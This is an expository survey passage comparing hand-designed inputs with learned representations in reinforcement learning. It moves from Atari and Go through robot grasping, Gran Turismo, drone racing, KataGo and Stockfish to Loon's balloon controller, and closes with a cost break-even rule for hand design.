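Blob-PROST ran much faster than DQN on the same processor, making between 56 and 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, compared with about 5 for DQN. At those speeds, 200 million frames would take Blob-PROST between one and a half and eight days and DQN almost four months. A graphics processor cut DQN's time to about a week.

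Some flaws in the comparison favored DQN, and others favored the hand-designed features. DeepMind tested DQN every 4 million frames and reported the score of the best set of weights, so a late collapse in performance would not show up. Liang and colleagues reported the score of the final weights, and in the game Up 'n Down many of their runs improved steadily and then suddenly collapsed. DQN's training also ended an episode whenever the agent lost a life, which relies on game-specific knowledge. But Liang and colleagues knew what had worked for DQN and built their features to imitate it. Their experiment shows that a fixed list of features can nearly match a learned representation, but not that people would have written that list without DQN's example.

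DQN did several times better than Blob-PROST in Star Gunner, Breakout and Atlantis. It tended to win at shooting games and at games that require a view of the whole screen, whereas a Blob-PROST feature relates only two objects at a time. Blob-PROST did several times better in Gravitar, Frostbite and Krull, and also did well in games with rare rewards, such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. Liang and colleagues suggest that games with rare rewards produce very small updates for a network that has to learn its features and behaviour together. Blob-PROST has its features from the start, so it only has to learn their weights from the few rewards it receives.

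### A fairer rerun

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) fixed several of these problems in a new comparison on 60 games, with 24 runs of Blob-PROST and five of DQN. Both agents used their current weights, and the games included "sticky actions", in which the console sometimes repeats the previous action so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence. Each agent did better than the other in the same number of games.

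The more useful result is how the comparison changed with experience. After 10 million frames, DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games. By 100 million, the two were comparable. The five games that researchers traditionally use to choose settings show the pattern:

| Game | Blob-PROST, 10M frames | DQN, 10M frames | Blob-PROST, 200M frames | DQN, 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 | 1,733 | 4,395 | 2,867 |
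| Beam Rider | 1,149 | 694 | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 748 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 | 212 | 760 | 824 |

Blob-PROST led in all five games at the start of training, and DQN led in four by the end, though only its lead in Beam Rider was large. This change with longer training matches the prediction of Sutton's Bitter Lesson, but the evidence is weak. DQN benefited less reliably from more data, reaching its highest score at 200 million frames in 35 of the 60 games, compared with 50 for Blob-PROST.

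### Learned agents since then

Agents that learn their own representation have become much better since 2017. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares several of them after 10 million frames, the point at which DQN had trailed hand-designed features in most games. DQN's median score across games was 0.12, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, scored 0.40, and Dreamer scored 1.25. Dreamer averaged 7,319 points in Asterix and 5,635 in Beam Rider. Blob-PROST scored lower in both games even with twenty times as much experience, although the scores come from separate studies.

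Better encoders may not explain all the progress. Dreamer also trains on imagined experience, and recent studies usually compare agents that learn their representations with one another, without including an updated hand-designed baseline. Nobody knows what score a modern learning algorithm would reach with Blob-PROST's features.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, went further by having a machine discover the learning rule itself. The discovered rule makes agents learn extra predictions, which identified upcoming events such as large rewards. People usually choose such auxiliary tasks by hand. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an Atari score of 13.86 for the resulting agent, averaged over the middle half of its results, or nearly 14 times the human score on the same kind of scale.

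Agents took longer to do well in games with rare rewards. According to DeepMind (2020), deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed to score in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. DeepMind's Agent57 then beat the human benchmark on the hardest games, where MuZero scored far below that benchmark. Agent57 gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, and agents that play only one copy still struggle. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested one such agent, Wayfarer, on ten especially difficult games. After 200 million frames, its median score was 0.69 of the human level, similar to Dreamer's. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall.

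Wayfarer's learned features also determine its skills. One network learns features that change slowly as the agent moves, such as which part of a building it is in. For each feature, another network learns one skill that raises its value and one that lowers it. Some things that change slowly, such as a clock, are outside the agent's control, so the first network is also trained as an inverse model, which steers the features towards things the agent can control. In a test after 100 million frames, learning these skills multiplied the median score by 2.5. The design resembles Sutton's OaK plan, in which features also become subproblems, and shows that a learned representation can help an agent explore.

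Specialised agents that learned from pixels still beat general AI models on most of these games. *AtariBench* (2026) compares them with current vision-language models, which take images and text, in 30-second tests. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

### AlphaGo's 48 input planes

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and capture stones by surrounding them. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Its networks received 48 planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of yes/no entries or constants. A few showed the stones and how recently each had been played. Most contained quantities computed from the rules by a program, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and how many stones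 a move would capture. Two showed whether a move would win or escape a ladder, a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board.

AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. The paper reports that it predicted 57.0% of them correctly with all the features and 55.7% with only the board and the move history. This suggests that the features hardly mattered, but the two networks also differed in width. The full results vary the number of filters (detectors) in each layer, the input planes, and the number of rotated and reflected copies of the board that the network averages over:

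| Filters | Planes | Copies averaged | Moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 4 (stones) | 1 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 12 (stones and history) | 1 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 48 (all) | 1 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 12 (stones and history) | 8 | 55.7% | 32% | 3% | 36.8 ms |
| 256 | 48 (all) | 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

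The table's win rates are against the network in the third row, which AlphaGo used in its matches. At equal width and without averaging, the hand-designed features added only 0.7 points of accuracy. But the network without them won just 34% of games when each network guided AlphaGo's search, a disadvantage of about 115 Elo points (a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one). Accuracy at predicting human moves is therefore a poor measure of the features' value. The network that reached 57.0% accuracy won only 5% of its games with search because it was so slow.

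The ladder planes may explain part of the gap. The 2016 network has one layer of 5-by-5 filters and eleven layers of 3-by-3 filters, so information can travel at most 2 + 11 = 13 points in any direction. A ladder can run further than that, so the hand-designed planes gave the network ladder results that it could not always have computed from the stones alone.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master

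A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the hand-designed features. It started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Its input was 17 planes, which encoded the positions of each side's stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. The history is necessary because the rules forbid certain repetitions, and a single board position doesn't show which moves would cause them.

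Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That version, AlphaGo Lee, differed in almost every way, so a better comparison is AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals:

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | hand-designed features | hand-designed features | stones and history |
| Start of training | human games | human games | random weights |
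| Rollouts | yes | yes | no |
| Network | separate convolutional networks | one residual network | one residual network |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

Rollouts are fast games that a program plays to the end to estimate who is winning. A simple model based on hand-written stone patterns chose the moves in AlphaGo's rollouts. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, which makes it possible to train far more layers.

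Zero beat Master 89 to 11 in a 100-game match. Both used the same kind of network and the same reinforcement learning and search algorithms, but Master also used hand-designed features, rollouts and human data. DeepMind reported no version that changed only one of these three, so the 327-point difference in rating is their combined effect. Removing the features may even have hurt Zero, with the other two changes more than making up for it.

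The table also shows a larger gain with no change in features. Master used the same hand-designed features and rollouts as AlphaGo Lee and ran on less hardware, but was 1,119 Elo points stronger. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and traced much of this gain to the design. Replacing the old convolutional layers with residual ones added over 600 Elo points. Combining the network that proposes moves with the one that judges positions added about 600 more, partly because one representation then had to serve both purposes. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), lists the simpler input among the improvements but gives most of the credit to the change of algorithm.

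Training on human games shows more cleanly how a better architecture can replace hand-designed features. When DeepMind trained Zero's architecture to predict human moves from the 17 simple planes, it got 60.4% right. The 2016 network had reached at most 57.0%, even with averaging and all 48 planes, which included hand-designed features.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned its own representation, learned ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo Master had hand-designed ladder features from the start. Zero's 29 million games of self-play over 40 days were enough for it to learn ladders, but a project with less computation might not learn them.

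### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the knowledge that people still supplied. DeepMind gave the program the exact rules, matched the input and the network to the board's grid, and used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program explored. AlphaZero did not use rotated and reflected boards, which had helped AlphaGo Zero in training, because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries.

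Even the "raw" board that AlphaZero receives in chess is partly designed by people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes an input of 119 planes, 14 for each of the last eight positions and 7 for the game as a whole. They include the right to castle on each side, the number of times a position has occurred, and a count of moves towards the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw. Eight positions can't show whether a king moved twenty moves ago or how long ago the last capture was. Someone who knew the rules worked out which parts of the past matter and added them to the input, so AlphaZero didn't have to learn to construct its state from a longer history.

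Schrittwieser and colleagues then used one algorithm, MuZero, for both board games and Atari. It searched with a learned model instead of the exact rules that AlphaZero had used.

Some programs built for a single game still give their networks inputs that people designed. These include KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and Stockfish, a leading chess program. Such inputs can be worth having when the aim is the strongest play at one game for a given amount of computing.

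### Architecture as hand design

In both Atari and Go, some of the gain attributed to learned features came from choices about the network. Liang and colleagues built three of those choices into a fixed list of features and came close to DQN's performance. In Go, two changes to the architecture added about 1,200 Elo points with the same training games, several times the difference between Master and Zero. This supports Brooks's objection to the Bitter Lesson, that people who stop writing features often still do design work elsewhere.

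Architectures tend to apply more widely than hand-designed features. Ladder planes are useful only in Go, whereas convolutional and residual layers came from image recognition, and DQN used one architecture for all 49 Atari games. Blob-PROST was also general, because its designers encoded a fact about how video games look and left out the rules of any particular game. A general feature set is therefore similar to an architecture. The main difference is that a network can learn to depart from its designers' assumptions, which Blob-PROST could not do in Asterix. Liang and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a learning agent that starts with a strong bias towards features like theirs and focuses on learning the exceptions.

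Built-in assumptions can also hurt performance as networks grow. Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight equivalent versions, and a network's filters can be built to respond identically to all of them. The 2016 AlphaGo paper reports that this may help small networks but hurts larger ones, because it prevents filters inside the network from recognising particular asymmetric patterns. DeepMind therefore left the symmetry out of the architecture. It trained both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero on rotated and reflected copies of positions, and during search both programs rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it. AlphaZero did neither, but its designers still matched the network to the grid of the board.

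## Can robots learn from camera images, or do they need measured positions?

A robot's camera images contain blur, shadows and objects that hide one another, unlike Atari screens and Go boards, which are clean and complete and which a program draws the same way every time. Engineers therefore often put an estimator between the sensors and the agent. This program, usually part hand-written and part learned, turns sensor readings into a short list of measured quantities, such as the robot's speed or its distance from an object. The alternative is to give the agent the images and let it find what it needs in them.

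Learning from images usually takes much more experience than learning from measured positions. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, agents that learned directly from images took more than 60 million steps on average before they stopped improving. On the harder tasks, they never caught up with agents that received hand-designed numerical inputs. In *State Representations as Incentives for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Petropoulakis, Gräf and colleagues (2023) start from that gap and test how the choice of input affects a real robot.

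### Grasping a box

Their task was to position a gripper above a foam box. The robot arm has seven joints, but the agent controlled only the gripper's speed in two horizontal directions, and it earned reward for getting closer to the box. After 400 steps, a fixed script lowered the gripper, closed it and lifted. A planner called Ruckig, which knows the whole system and learns nothing, set the standard. The learning agents all used PPO for 1.5 million simulated steps, with these inputs:

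- **Nine numbers:** the box's offset from the gripper in two directions, and the seven joint angles.
- **Predicted numbers:** the same nine quantities, which a network estimated from a camera image.
- **Plain encoder:** 128 numbers from an encoder that had learned to reconstruct the image.
- **Guided encoder:** 128 numbers from an encoder that had also learned to outline the gripper and the box.
- **Joint training:** the image itself, with only the reward to train the encoder.

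The image-based agents trained on simulated pictures with random changes to lighting, textures and camera position. The table gives the share of successful grasps:

| Input | Simulation, mean of five runs | Simulation, best model | Simulation with altered scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with full knowledge | 100% | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Nine numbers | 100% | 100% | not tested | 100% |
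| Guided encoder | 96.0% | 100% | 78% | 84% |
| Plain encoder | 82.4% | 92% | 70% | 60% |
| Predicted numbers | 91.6% | 94% | 70% | 52% |
| Joint training | 54.8% | 78% | 44% | 24% |

The guided encoder was the best way to use images, but some of its success came from people deciding in advance that the gripper and the box mattered. The plain encoder had the usual weakness of reconstruction, which gives little weight to the gripper and the box because they fill only a small part of the picture.

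Predicting the nine numbers worked well in simulation but did worse than the plain encoder on the robot. Petropoulakis and colleagues blame errors in the predicted joint angles. On an arm 1.5 metres long, an error of 2 degrees can put the gripper about 5 centimetres from its estimated position. The gripper opens to 85 millimetres and the box is 50 millimetres wide, which leaves 17.5 millimetres on each side when the gripper is centred. Predicting the gripper's position directly might have worked better, but the researchers kept the joint angles so that both agents would use the same quantities.

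Even agents given exact numbers benefited from training with noise. Adding 5% random noise to the nine numbers doubled the training time. Both versions grasped the box every time on the real robot, but the one trained without noise moved jerkily and overshot.

The comparison somewhat favours the nine-number agent. The researchers chose most of PPO's settings using that agent and retuned only two for the others. It also received the box's position as an input, so the results don't account for the difficulty of locating the box.

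### When a list of numbers is harder to learn from

Agents sometimes learn better from images than from exact numbers. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, built Pharos, a library of simple games that can present the same situation either as an image or as a list of numbers that describes it completely. They trained DQN on both versions. In some small grid worlds, where the list contains little more than the agent's coordinates, the agent did better with numbers. In variants of Breakout and of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it did better with images. In another kind of small grid world, which has penalty squares, it did poorly with both.

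Both versions contain the same information, so the difference must come from its form and from the network that reads it. This resembles the catching game, where a weighted sum could not use the offset as a plain number. The lists for Freeway and Breakout have to describe many objects, and Conserva and colleagues suggest that neural networks handle such lists badly because they tend to learn smooth functions, though they did not test this. The image agent also had a convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about space, while the other agent had a fully connected one.

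Standard measures of a task's difficulty, such as how many steps it takes to get from one situation to another, together with the type of game, explained about 60% of the variation in DQN's results with lists but only 30% with images. But the Pharos images are as clean as Atari's, so the advantage of images may not carry over to a real camera.

### Gran Turismo: from a track map to a windscreen view

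*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sophy, an agent that raced in the PlayStation simulator Gran Turismo using measured positions instead of images. Ten times a second, Sophy received 60 points along each edge of the track and 60 along the centre line, covering the next six seconds of driving, or about 500 metres at 300 km/h. It also received the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of its own car and those nearby.

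Sophy was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, but it trained for at least nine more days, using more than 45,000 hours of simulated driving in all. It then beat three top drivers in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. In a team competition over three races, four Sophy cars scored 104 points and four of the world's best players scored 52. People designed the inputs and much else, including penalties for collisions and practice scenarios that a retired competitive player helped choose. Describing the track to Sophy as points worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

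A real car has no exact feed of its opponents' positions. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, therefore restricted the driver to what a car could sense for itself. The driver received a 64-by-64 colour image of the road and 17 numbers, including speed, acceleration and recent steering. Training used two networks, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated the return from each action. Only the actor drives after training, so the critic could use privileged information, in this case 177 points describing the shape of the track ahead.

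The agent trained for 12 to 24 million network updates, depending on the track, with experience from 20 consoles. On each of three tracks, the researchers compared it with more than 130,000 players who had driven the same car. It beat the fastest human time in 94.0% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa. It was about as fast as a retrained Sophy, and lost time to Sophy mostly in curves, perhaps because Sophy knew the exact shape of the track further ahead.

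Vasco and colleagues also found that the agent depended on its training conditions. When the critic got images instead of track points, the agent was slower, and one of five training runs failed completely. The finished agent could not complete a lap at a different time of day. Images took time to reach the agent, so the researchers paused the simulator until each action arrived. The agent beat the fastest human in 94.0% of laps with these pauses and 69.3% when the game ran in real time. A version that had also trained in real time did so in only 7.45%.

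Those laps were on an empty track. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, started the image-based agent at the back of a grid with 19 computer-controlled cars. They gave the actor a recurrent memory and the critic the track points and the positions and movements of up to 14 nearby cars. A former world champion, a strong amateur and Sophy raced the same opponents. On the narrow Tokyo track, the image-based agent finished further ahead of the field than any of the three. Lee and colleagues think this is because Sophy's inputs describe each opponent as a point and omit which way its car is facing, which the image shows. If so, this is an example of the ceiling argument.

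The image-based agent only matched Sophy at Spa, and at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than either Sophy or the human champion. For this comparison, Sophy had trained only against the game's built-in drivers, not the more varied opponents used in 2022.

### Drones: from a state estimate to pixels

In drone racing, pilots fly through a series of gates while watching video from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a real drone with a controller that takes 31 numbers as input rather than images. Fifteen describe the drone's position, speed and orientation, twelve give the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the last command. Swift estimates the drone's position from the camera and motion sensors, but this estimate drifts at high speed.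 To correct the drift, a neural network finds the gates in the image, and the system uses them with a map of the track.

Swift's policy trained for 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then flew the drone for about 50 seconds, compared its state estimates with measurements from an accurate motion-capture system, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps with the errors added to the simulator. In simulated tests, a policy trained only on exact measurements could not finish a lap once the measurements became noisy. So designers who give a policy a measured state also have to model the measurement errors.

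The autonomous drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It reacted faster than the pilots and could sense its own acceleration, which they could not. But its gate detector relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make the system fail.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, removed the position estimate and the motion sensors but kept a gate detector. Their policy receives its last three commands and an 84-by-84-pixel image showing only the inner edges of the gates. This input is still partly hand-designed, because people chose which part of the scene to include. That choice also made training practical, since the simulator could draw the edges in less than a tenth of a millisecond without rendering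 the rest of the scene.

On the same tracks, a policy given the true state trained in about three hours, while an image-based policy took about a day. In six real flights, the image-based policy completed every run, with laps of 4.68 seconds against 4.70 for the policy given measured state. However, it passed the gates less accurately, on average 49 centimetres from the centre compared with 37.

Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, removed the gate detector too. They trained Dreamer on ordinary colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, without an expert to copy. It learned to fly all three tracks, while PPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, learned nothing useful in 20 million steps. That is a short trial for PPO, since Geles and colleagues gave it 400 million steps on much simpler pictures. Here is how the three systems compare, although they ran on different computers:

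| System | What the policy receives | Simulated steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 31 numbers from an estimator | 100 million, then 20 million | 50 minutes, plus fine-tuning |
| Geles and colleagues | edges of the gates | 400 million | about a day |
| Romero and colleagues | colour images | about 10 million | about 240 hours |

Dreamer needed the fewest steps but by far the most time, because it also had to learn a model of the world. Its policy flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second, but the images it received came from a simulator that rendered the track as the drone moved. So the test shows that the policy could handle real flight, but leaves open whether it could handle images from a real camera. Neither of the two pixel-based systems raced human pilots.

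### Training with information the robot won't have

Most of these systems gave the critic more information than the policy. In a simple form of actor-critic training, the policy $\pi$ changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid o)\; Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes and $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate from the true state $s$. Actions with high estimates become more likely. The critic can learn accurate estimates quickly because it doesn't have to interpret images or guess at what is out of view. The policy gets better feedback but still learns to act from its own sensors. This fits Amortila and colleagues' result on revealing the true states after training episodes.

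Giving the critic privileged information, such as the true state, can determine whether an agent succeeds. When Geles and colleagues removed the true state from the critic, the success rate was 0% on all three tracks. Lee and colleagues' agent failed to win most of its test races without privileged information in the critic.

Another approach is teacher-student training. A teacher policy first learns from the true state, which is relatively easy, and a student then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from images. With continuous actions, the student typically minimises

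$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \rVert^2\big].$$

If several true states produce the same observation, the student's best imitation is the average of the teacher's actions in those states. That average can be the worst possible action. In the windy catching game, suppose the ball is one row up, directly above the paddle, and the student sees a single picture. The teacher knows the wind, so it moves left (−1) in half the games and right (+1) in the other half. The student's best imitation is 0, so it stays put and misses every time.

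A privileged critic avoids this mistake. It rates staying at −1 in either wind, while moving left earns +1 in one wind and −1 in the other, for an average of 0. The policy therefore learns to move and catches half the balls. To catch them all, it needs a second picture, however good its critic is. Memory was just as important on the race track, where Lee and colleagues' agent could not overtake any cars without it.

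A teacher policy that is given measured positions can also be a bad example for a camera-based student, because it doesn't need to keep anything in view. One of the state-based drone policies that Geles and colleagues tested flew a figure-of-eight track in about 3.6 seconds a lap, without regard to where its camera pointed. When trained with a reward for facing the next gate, it took about 4.9 seconds. A student with only a camera could not safely copy the faster version, because the gates would keep leaving its view. Their image-based policy failed much more often when no gate was visible for several frames.

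Romero and colleagues' drone learned to face the gates without being rewarded for it, because it depended on the images from the start. When the researchers added two gates that it didn't have to fly through, it began to look at those too, probably to work out its position. They also describe an earlier drone system whose policy first copied an expert with access to the full state, then improved through reinforcement learning. The second stage can correct behavior that works for the expert but not for a robot with a camera.

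Both kinds of privileged training need a simulator that knows the true state, and neither makes simulated images look real. The picture of gate edges is one solution, because it looks nearly the same in simulation and in reality. Geles and colleagues trained their detector to produce it from real video, using 80,000 labelled real and artificial images but no real photographs of the room where the drone later flew.

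## When is hand design worth its cost?

Swift, the racing drone, trained far faster than a drone that learned from colour images, but people had to build its gate detector, map the track and measure the errors in its position estimates. Hand design is worthwhile only if it saves more than such work takes.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a design costs $D$. Training an agent with it costs $T$, and training one without it to the same standard costs $f$ times as much. Each training run then saves $fT - T$, so a design that serves $n$ runs pays for itself when

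$$D < n \times T \times (f - 1).$$

All costs must be in the same unit, usually money, and $D$ includes the cost of maintaining the design. If $f$ is 1 or less, the design never pays for itself, no matter how many runs use it.

$f$ depends on the score the agent has to reach. Blob-PROST, the hand-designed feature set for Atari, led DQN in all five sample games early in training but trailed it in four of them by the end. In those four games, $f$ is above 1 for a modest score and below 1 for a high one. An engineer who measures $f$ early in training may therefore choose the wrong representation for a long run.

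### What Go knowledge saved KataGo

Wu (2020) measured $f$ for KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo starts from random play and learns from games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, but its network also receives inputs that describe Go tactics. Of its 18 input planes, nine show basic facts such as the stones and the last five moves. The other nine, computed from the rules, mark groups with one, two or three liberties (empty points next to the group), stones that a ladder can capture, moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder, and areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes.

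Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, each time leaving out one component. The run without the Go-specific inputs also left out two small optimisations that shorten the end of the game. After the same amount of computation, the runs had these ratings:

| Component left out | Elo rating | Extra training factor | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 | |
| Varying how long the program searches | 1,242 | 1.37 | no |
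| Forced exploration with corrected training targets | 1,276 | 1.25 | no |
| Layers that pool information from the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 | no |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 | no |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1,139 | 1.65 | yes |
| Go-specific inputs and two optimisations | 1,168 | 1.55 | yes |

The factor is the ratio of the computation two runs needed to reach the same rating. The run without the Go-specific inputs ended at a rating of 1,168, and the full version reached that rating with about 65% of the computation, which gives $1/0.65 \approx 1.55$.

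KataGo's main run used about 27 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. The saving on one run of that size is therefore

$$1.4 \times (1.55 - 1) = 0.77 \text{ GPU-years}.$$

If a GPU cost $2 an hour, the saved GPU time would be worth about $13,500, or a few weeks of an engineer's pay. Wu didn't have to invent the inputs, because they resembled those of earlier Go programs. Any later run can reuse them.

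The estimate assumes that the factor from the two-day runs holds for all 19 days. Wu suspected that several of the techniques became more effective as training went on, but the Go-specific inputs could become less valuable, because a network with more time can learn about ladders by itself. The saving would be 0.42 GPU-years with a factor of 1.3 and 1.4 GPU-years with a factor of 2. Wu measured computation by counting network evaluations, adjusted for network size, so the factor leaves out the time KataGo spends computing the ladder planes.

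Most of KataGo's efficiency came from sources other than its Go-specific inputs. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years to reach top strength, and KataGo surpassed it with roughly 1/50 of the computation. If the factor of 1.55 held throughout, KataGo without its Go-specific inputs would still have needed only about 1/32 of ELF OpenGo's computation. The six factors in the table multiply to about 9.1, which is less than the fiftyfold reduction. Wu attributes part of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation, and thinks the short runs understate what the techniques contributed.

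The largest factor also came from knowledge of Go, but Wu put that knowledge into the training targets instead of the inputs. A network that learns only from wins and losses has to infer which part of the board led to a loss. If it also predicts who will own each point, the errors show where it misjudged the position. Designing this auxiliary task took knowledge of Go, but the network still learns its own features for it.

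The rule also expresses Sutton's Bitter Lesson in terms of money. When computers get cheaper, the computation that hand design saves is worth less, but engineers' pay doesn't fall. At a tenth of the GPU price, KataGo's Go-specific inputs would save $1,350 per run. But developers often respond to cheaper computation with longer runs, which raises $T$ again.

### The cost of each decision

A deployed agent also needs computation for every decision. Suppose it makes $N$ decisions, each costing $c_{\text{with}}$ with the design and $c_{\text{without}}$ without it. The design then pays when

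$$D < nT(f-1) + N\,(c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}}).$$

The new term is positive if designed inputs let a smaller network do the same job, and negative if the inputs are slow to compute.

$N$ is enormous in chess programs because they evaluate each position they look at while searching ahead. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish searches over 500 million positions a second. AlphaGo's 2016 network took 4.8 milliseconds to evaluate one position, long enough for Stockfish to search 2.4 million. Even a small increase in the time needed to evaluate each position would mean Stockfish could search far fewer of them.

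Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned in test games. The Stockfish project then added a small neural network that made the engine more than 80 Elo points stronger in tests. Version 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the handcrafted formula altogether.

The network is fast because each input is a yes/no feature that records which piece stands on which square, together with the position of a king. The first layer adds up one list of weights for each feature that is present, which takes about 30 additions with 30 pieces on the board. An ordinary move changes the square of only one piece, so the program can subtract one list and add another instead of starting again.

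Then, in November 2025, developers added new hand-designed features called "threat inputs", described in the change notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Each feature stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares, and is present when the first piece attacks the second. For example, a white knight on f3 attacks a black pawn on e5, so the feature for that pair is present. A network could work this out from the positions of the two pieces, but that would use capacity that a very small network can hardly spare.

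On ARM processors, the new version gained 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo points over 73,728 games, which means it scored about 52% of the available points, where an equal opponent would score 50%. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so the gain already accounts for any loss of speed. The work took more than half a year, and its discussion thread grew to over 11,000 messages. Parts of the idea came from three other chess programs, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, so the design work was spread over several projects.

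Stockfish still depends on learning to evaluate positions. Its developers train the network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. The hand-designed inputs help Stockfish's much smaller network reproduce those evaluations quickly. This training uses stored positions and finishes before the program plays, so a bad move can't change what the network learns from next. Stockfish is good evidence about how much computation decisions take, but it doesn't show whether an agent should learn features from its own experience as it acts.

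Designed inputs can also help a larger chess network. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues trained networks on more than a million games between strong human players. They added inputs such as the difference in material, the pieces giving check and whether the players' bishops stand on opposite colours, and removed the player's colour and the move number. The new inputs added about 100 Elo points, although a network could compute all of them from the inputs it already had. Their best architecture change, mixing convolutional layers with transformer blocks, added only about 30. A million games is little data compared with self-play, so the inputs might matter less to a network that trained for longer.

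### Steering balloons with an estimate of the wind

Deployed controllers often combine designed inputs with learned behaviour. Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The aim was to keep each balloon within 50 kilometres of a ground station. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down to an altitude where the wind blew the right way.

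The balloon can measure the wind only where it is, and forecasts are often wrong, so Loon's learning agent received an estimate that combined the measurements with the forecast. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) explains that this estimate covers the winds at every altitude and includes a measure of uncertainty. A statistical method called a Gaussian process learns from the forecast's errors along the balloon's path. If the forecast is 3 metres per second too high at one altitude, the method lowers it by nearly that much at nearby altitudes and by less further away. The agent also received quantities such as the balloon's battery charge.

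Loon's learned controller got its behaviour from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that engineers had spent many years tuning StationSeeker, the earlier hand-written controller, while the learning system took a few weeks. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Loon then put it into normal operation. Learned behaviour did better than hand-written behaviour, but Loon kept the designed inputs and reported no comparison with an agent that learned from the raw forecasts and measurements.

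Later work suggests that the inputs were not what limited the agent. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, wrote down the balloon's physics and used it to plan 12 hours ahead, making a new plan every 72 minutes. The planner received the same estimate of the wind as Loon's agent. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, they compared the two:

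| | Planner with written physics | Loon's learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Battery safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.0011 seconds |

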